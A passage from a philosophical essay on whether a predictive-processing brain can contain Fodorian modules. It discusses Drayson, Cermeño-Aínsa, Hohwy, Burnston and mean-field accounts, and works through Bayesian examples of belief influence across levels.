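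The outgoing signals should differ too. When a person holds her arm in the same position against a heavier load, the muscle commands change but the expected position does not. A copy of the command should therefore change with the load, while a prediction of position should stay the same. The grasping study found some force-related information in the activity that the two areas shared. This could reflect a copied command, but it could also reflect a prediction, because people expect to feel more pressure when they grip harder. To distinguish the two, an experiment would have to vary the command while keeping every expected sensation the same, including the feeling of effort.

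## Can a predictive mind contain modules?

Predictive processing seems to rule out modules, even if movements are not predictions and the theory covers only perception. It treats perceiving and thinking as parts of one hierarchy, in which every level works the same way and depends on the level above.

Anatomy gives this picture some support. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) points out that when one area of the neocortex sends signals forward to another, the second area also sends signals back. According to the theory, the forward signals carry prediction errors and the returning signals carry predictions. Low levels predict fine details over short times, such as an edge at one point in view, while high levels predict more abstract and lasting things, such as the room being one's own office.

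Each level combines predictions with evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis (its probability before the evidence arrives) by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Drayson (2017), in *Modularity and the Predictive Mind*, gives the example of walking into her office. The hypothesis that the furniture is where she left it has a much higher prior than the hypothesis that it is on the ceiling, so she would need much stronger evidence to see it on the ceiling. Each level gets its priors from the level above, and the brain learns them from earlier input.

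Many philosophers have concluded that perception and thought are continuous. Andy Clark wrote in 2013 that they are "profoundly unified and, in important respects, continuous". Jakob Hohwy, another defender of predictive processing, wrote that beliefs and perceptual experiences are fundamentally the same thing, namely expectations. Facchin and Viola, in *Structure and function in the predictive brain*, say the theory explains all cognition by a single operation, reducing prediction error.

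A separate argument is that if every level of perception gets its priors from above, no part of it can be isolated from thought. Gary Lupyan holds that "predictive systems are penetrable systems", and Petra Vetter and Albert Newen call predictive coding "an extreme form of cognitive penetration". Jona Vance and Dustin Stokes also classify it as a non-modular account of the mind.

### Does one kind of computation mean one system?

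Drayson replies to the continuity argument that Fodor also thought perception and reasoning use the same kind of computation. He held that both apply rules to representations, and that modules differ from thought in the information they can use. Two systems can compute in the same way without having access to each other's information, so there could still be modules even though every level reduces prediction error.

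She adds that a system can look continuous when described in detail but divide into parts when described more coarsely. Martin Davies made this point about connectionist networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. The connections may show no boundary, yet the network's abilities may be separable when it performs a task. Even if no sharp line separates perception from thought, there can be clear cases of each at the two ends of the hierarchy.

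Cermeño-Aínsa (2024), in *Predictive Architectures Cannot Be Modular*, answers that the continuity between perception and thought holds in coarse descriptions too. On his view, seeing an apple and thinking about the future differ only in how much stored knowledge and sensory input they involve. He thinks perception without any contribution from knowledge hardly ever occurs in everyday life. If modules appear only when we describe the mind coarsely, they are just a way of talking about it.

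Perception's use of stored knowledge is a problem for modules only if that knowledge lies outside the perceptual system. Cermeño-Aínsa suggests that the Müller-Lyer illusion may come from a deeply ingrained belief that fins at the ends of lines indicate depth, which would make the illusion a weak case of cognitive penetration. Fodor would place this assumption in the visual system's own database, so the illusion would not be a case of thought influencing vision.

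Lupyan offers opponents of modules a better explanation of the illusion. The assumptions that produce it also help people see ordinary scenes correctly, so a system that minimises overall error should keep them even if they cause a mistake about one drawing. If he is right, vision might have access to the belief that the lines are equal but not use it, and the illusion would be weaker evidence for encapsulation than Fodor thought.

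Cermeño-Aínsa is right that a coarse description is easy to give, since almost any system can be divided up in some way. So Drayson needs an independent test of whether the parts are modules. Encapsulation is one, but applying it requires asking whether thought can influence the low levels, which is the subject of the other argument.

### Can clear evidence keep beliefs out?

The philosopher Fiona Macpherson concludes that accepting predictive coding doesn't settle whether cognitive penetration exists. One reason is that a high level of the hierarchy need not contain a person's beliefs. A person's brain may expect light to come from above even if the person has never thought about it. Drayson says that penetration, in the sense that matters to philosophers, requires beliefs that belong to the person. Cermeño-Aínsa replies that a person's beliefs and desires do affect perception. He cites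 the experiments on desirable objects, and Susanna Siegel's case of someone who sees another person's face as irritated because they believe that person is upset with them. But the experiments are disputed, and people might judge a face to be irritated without its looking any different to them.

Hohwy argues that the hierarchy insulates its levels from one another. Each level exchanges signals only with its neighbours, sending predictions down and receiving prediction errors back, so it has no direct access to what a lower level represents. He thinks high levels can influence much lower ones only when the sensory evidence is noisy or uncertain.

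A calculation shows why clear evidence would have this effect. Suppose that a belief raises the prior probability of an edge at some point from 0.44 to 0.56. Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if there is an edge than if there isn't. In good light it might be 100. The final probability of an edge is then 0.987 without the belief and 0.992 with it, so the belief makes little difference. In fog, the evidence might be equally likely either way, giving a strength of 1. The probabilities then stay at 0.44 and 0.56, and the belief has its full effect.

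The belief enters the calculation in both cases, and the evidence merely outweighs it in good light, so the process is not encapsulated. A Fodor module would not use the belief even in fog. The two views therefore make different predictions about ambiguous scenes, and experiments with unclear images are especially useful for testing them.

*Challenges to the Modularity Thesis Under the Bayesian Brain Models* (2019) explains that, in predictive processing, attention changes the precision of prediction errors, which determines how much they count. The paper compares this to a statistical test, in which researchers divide a difference by its standard error, so a smaller standard error makes the same difference count for more. Defenders of encapsulation often say that attention only changes what vision receives, as switching on a light does. A predictive theorist can't treat attention as acting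 only before vision begins, because this weighting happens at every level.

The same paper cites evidence that expecting a stimulus makes people readier to report it but no better at telling whether it is there. This finding is compatible both with predictions that reach early vision and with predictions that affect only the final decision, because a change in a prior should have this effect wherever in the brain it occurs. The change multiplies the odds that the stimulus is present by the same amount whether or not it is, so it can't help to distinguish the two cases.

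### A belief that stops halfway

Drayson's main argument is that one level may influence the level below it, and that level the next, without the top influencing the bottom. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, each day's weather influences the next day's, but the weather at the turn of the last century doesn't seem to influence today's. Similarly, thought could influence the levels just beneath it without influencing the lowest ones.

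An example with three levels shows that this is possible. Someone walks into a shared office and believes that the desk in front of her is either Anna's or Ben's. This belief is level A. Level B represents the object on the desk, which could be Anna's mug, Ben's mug or a lamp. Level C represents whether there is a vertical edge at a certain point. Suppose that the mugs have the same shape:

| Object (level B) | Probability if she believes it is Anna's desk | Probability if she believes it is Ben's desk | Probability of the edge (level C), given the object |
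|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's mug | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ben's mug | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Lamp | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The overall probability of the edge is the same whichever desk she believes it is:

Anna's desk: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42

Ben's desk: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42

Her belief strongly affects which object she expects, and the object strongly affects whether there is an edge. But the belief only shifts probability between the two mugs, which are equally likely to produce the edge.

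If Ben's mug has straighter sides, so that its probability of producing the edge is 0.5, the result changes:

Anna's desk: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.44

Ben's desk: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.56

The belief now reaches the lowest level. Insulation is possible in a predictive hierarchy, but the hierarchy doesn't guarantee it.

The identical mugs also show that probabilistic dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. The object depends on the belief and the edge depends on the object, but the edge doesn't depend on the belief. Drayson says that probabilistic dependence always passes along a chain and that only causal influence can fail to do so. Correcting this detail helps her conclusion, which no longer needs a special theory of causation.

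It doesn't support her suggestion that influence fades with distance, which is a different process. Suppose each level has two states, and changing one level shifts the probability of a state in the next by 0.6. The effect is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 after two steps and about 0.006 after ten, which is too small to matter, though it never reaches zero. If each step instead preserved 0.98 of the effect, about 0.82 would remain after ten. So whether thought affects the lowest levels depends on the number of steps and the strength of each, and the general theory specifies neither.

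Drayson accepts that the top level could occasionally influence the bottom one, and that her modules might overlap and change their boundaries. An effect from the level just above would count as happening within a module. She thinks some of these modules could still be encapsulated in Fodor's sense, since they can use only some of the organism's information. If not, she would use Burnston and Cohen's definition, on which a module is a process sensitive to only a limited range of factors. A predictive mind meets that definition much more easily, but the claim that it is modular becomes weaker. A level that used only its neighbour's predictions would qualify even if those predictions were regularly influenced by a person's beliefs.

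### Do loops restore the influence of thought?

Cermeño-Aínsa objects that predictive processing would fail without influence across several levels, because high levels could not help predict sensory input. This doesn't follow, because each level only has to predict the one below. A belief about whose desk it is should help predict which mug is there, but if the possible mugs have the same shape, the belief doesn't help predict the mug's edge.

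He also cites a theorem by Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober. If its conditions hold, the weather a century ago still has an infinitesimal influence on today's weather. This result agrees with the calculation of fading influence and counts against complete isolation. But an infinitesimal influence would not make a person's beliefs matter to what she sees.

His most important objection is that Drayson treats the brain as a chain of one-way influences, when its levels influence one another in loops, so information could keep circulating instead of fading. Hipólito and Kirchhoff (2019), in *The Predictive Brain*, similarly argue that studying the brain with models that contain no loops may be misguided. They reject three arguments for combining modules with predictive processing. According to the Active Inference Institute's *ActInf Livestream #035* (2022), these are Hohwy's comparison of the brain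 to a courtroom with separate witnesses, Drayson's argument about influence, and an argument based on statistical boundaries called Markov blankets.

Signals that travel both ways between neighbouring levels don't by themselves undermine Drayson's argument. Suppose the woman in the office glimpses something that is three times more likely if there is an edge. This evidence also makes the lamp more likely, so it has effects further up. But with identical mugs, the probability of the edge rises from 0.42 to about 0.68 whichever desk she believes it is. A direct connection from the belief to the edge could change this result, and the looped model that Cermeño-Aínsa prefers does connect the highest and lowest of its three levels. Experiments would have to show whether the brain has such connections and whether they carry what people believe.

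In *A tale of two architectures*, Davoody Beni (2022) defends a modest, partial separation of functions against Hipólito and Kirchhoff. He argues that they overlook that looped networks and Markov blankets are scientists' models of the brain. He says that modularity may also be relative to a model, but that science can't do without models. A loop in a model of brain recordings shows that activity in one area helps to predict activity in another, not that the second area uses beliefs, so he seems right that it doesn't refute encapsulation. However, the need for models doesn't show that we need modular ones. Fodor also made a stronger claim, that vision can't use most of what a person knows, however scientists model it.

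### A break between concepts and movement

Hohwy suggests that high-level predictions may sometimes be too coarse to correct fine sensory detail. Burnston (2021), in *Bayes, Predictive Processing, and the Cognitive Architecture of Motor Control*, objects that every level is supposed to be coarser than the one below. If coarse predictions can't guide finer ones, the problem affects every level of the hierarchy. If they can, coarseness doesn't explain why their influence stops.

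Burnston instead looks for a boundary where the form of representation changes. Concepts such as "grasp" represent categories, while the motor system represents positions, angles and forces as values on a scale. He argues that the motor system can generalise and choose between movements without using concepts.

David Franklin and Daniel Wolpert asked people to guide a cursor to a target and shifted the cursor during the movement. The participants' muscles began to correct for the shift within about 90 milliseconds, too soon for the correction to be deliberate, but only if the shift would otherwise have made them miss. Daniel Braun and colleagues trained people with sideways shifts of the cursor and then tested them with vertical ones. These participants' movements became more variable mainly in the sideways direction, as if they were searching among the kinds of correction they had already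 learned.

On Burnston's account, a thought can draw attention to a target or select something the motor system has already learned, but it doesn't predict the details of the movement. A tennis coach who calls for a forehand doesn't have to specify the angle of the elbow. Burnston's account resembles Mylopoulos's proposal that intentions point to stored motor schemas, and both have difficulty explaining movements a person has never made before.

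The experiments show that people can make and learn these corrections without concepts, but not that the motor system is unable to use a belief when one would help. The experiments in which people adapted to a rotated cursor even though they knew about the rotation are better evidence of this inability.

Burnston describes a motor system that represents the position and shape of a target together with the movements needed to reach it. If he is right, a predictive mind could separate conceptual thought from a system that handles both seeing and moving, but this would not separate perception from action.

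### Modules as statistical factors

Parr, Sajid and Friston (2020), in *Modules or Mean-Fields?*, propose that what people call a module is a factor of a probability distribution. Calculating the probability of every combination of the brain's hidden states would be too hard. A common approximation, called a mean-field approximation, replaces the full distribution with a product of simpler ones:

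probability of all the states ≈ factor 1 × factor 2 × factor 3 × …

Each factor covers some of the states and can be updated separately. It still depends on related factors, but only through their average values. Parr and colleagues say this is, in a sense, encapsulation, because updating one factor doesn't require another factor's full distribution.

A simulation of 17 interacting parts and four sensory inputs illustrates the idea. Changing one input affected the parts along one branch but not those along another. Parts near the centre responded to inputs to both branches, but more slowly and for longer. The system therefore seemed to have specialised streams that later combined, although its equations specified only which parts interacted and how.

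However, information about averages can be enough for a belief to affect perception. Let p be the estimate of how yellow a photographed banana looks, and b the estimate of how yellow it ought to look. The eyes signal 0 and the person's knowledge of bananas suggests 9. If the two factors give equal weight to each other and to their own evidence, they settle where:

p = (0 + b) / 2

b = (p + 9) / 2

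This gives p = 3 and b = 6, so the grey banana looks somewhat yellow. If the person learns that this variety is grey, the 9 becomes 0, and both estimates fall to 0. A belief has therefore changed the result of the appearance factor, even though that factor received only an average from the other factor.

The factors don't exchange information about uncertainty. If each of the three differences in the example (between p and the signal, between p and b, and between b and 9) has an expected variance of 1, the correct variance of p is about 0.67. The mean-field calculation gives 0.5 because it treats the average of b as exact. The approximation simplifies each factor but underestimates its variance.

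Cermeño-Aínsa cites this work as showing that a predictive brain can restrict information without modules. Parr and colleagues are less opposed to modularity. They say their account preserves specialisation and encapsulation and does not definitively reject the modular view. But they use "encapsulation" to describe how much detail one factor receives from another, whereas Fodor's term is about whether a perceptual system can use what the person believes.

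### Is statistical independence encapsulation?

The argument from Markov blankets also depends on what separates the parts of a system. A Markov blanket is a set of states that screens one part off from the rest, so that once the blanket's states are known, the states beyond it give no further information about that part. In the office example, the object on the desk screens off the edge from the woman's belief about whose desk it is. Once it is certain that the object is Ben's mug, her belief gives no further information about the edge.

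This is true in both versions of the example, including the one where the belief raises the probability of the edge from 0.44 to 0.56. The blanket lets the belief's influence through, but only by way of the level between them. *Multiscale integration* describes how smaller blankets can sit within larger ones while all the parts still form one integrated system. Such boundaries help describe the brain, but they are not the kind of barrier Fodor had in mind.

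Complete statistical independence isn't enough for encapsulation either. When the mugs are identical, the edge is independent of the woman's belief about the desk, but only because the mugs have the same shape. If she learned that Ben's mug had straighter sides, the same system would start using her belief about the desk. An encapsulated system couldn't use that belief even when it was relevant.

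Encapsulation also doesn't require perception and belief to be independent. When a dog is in the road, a person's visual system usually represents a dog and she usually believes that there is one. The two states are strongly correlated even if her visual system can't use any of her beliefs, because the belief comes from what she sees.

Defenders of modules cannot show that every level is encapsulated by treating the predictions a level receives as part of its input, because the level above revises those predictions in response to errors while the lower level is still working.

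A predictive brain could contain a module in Fodor's sense if some low level had its own priors, which no higher level could change while the low level was working. Hohwy allows that perceptual systems may contain general assumptions, such as that light comes from above. Experience might slowly alter these assumptions, as it can alter a module's database. A brain with such a module could still use prediction errors to perceive, but it would not fit the claim that every level gets all its priors from the level above.
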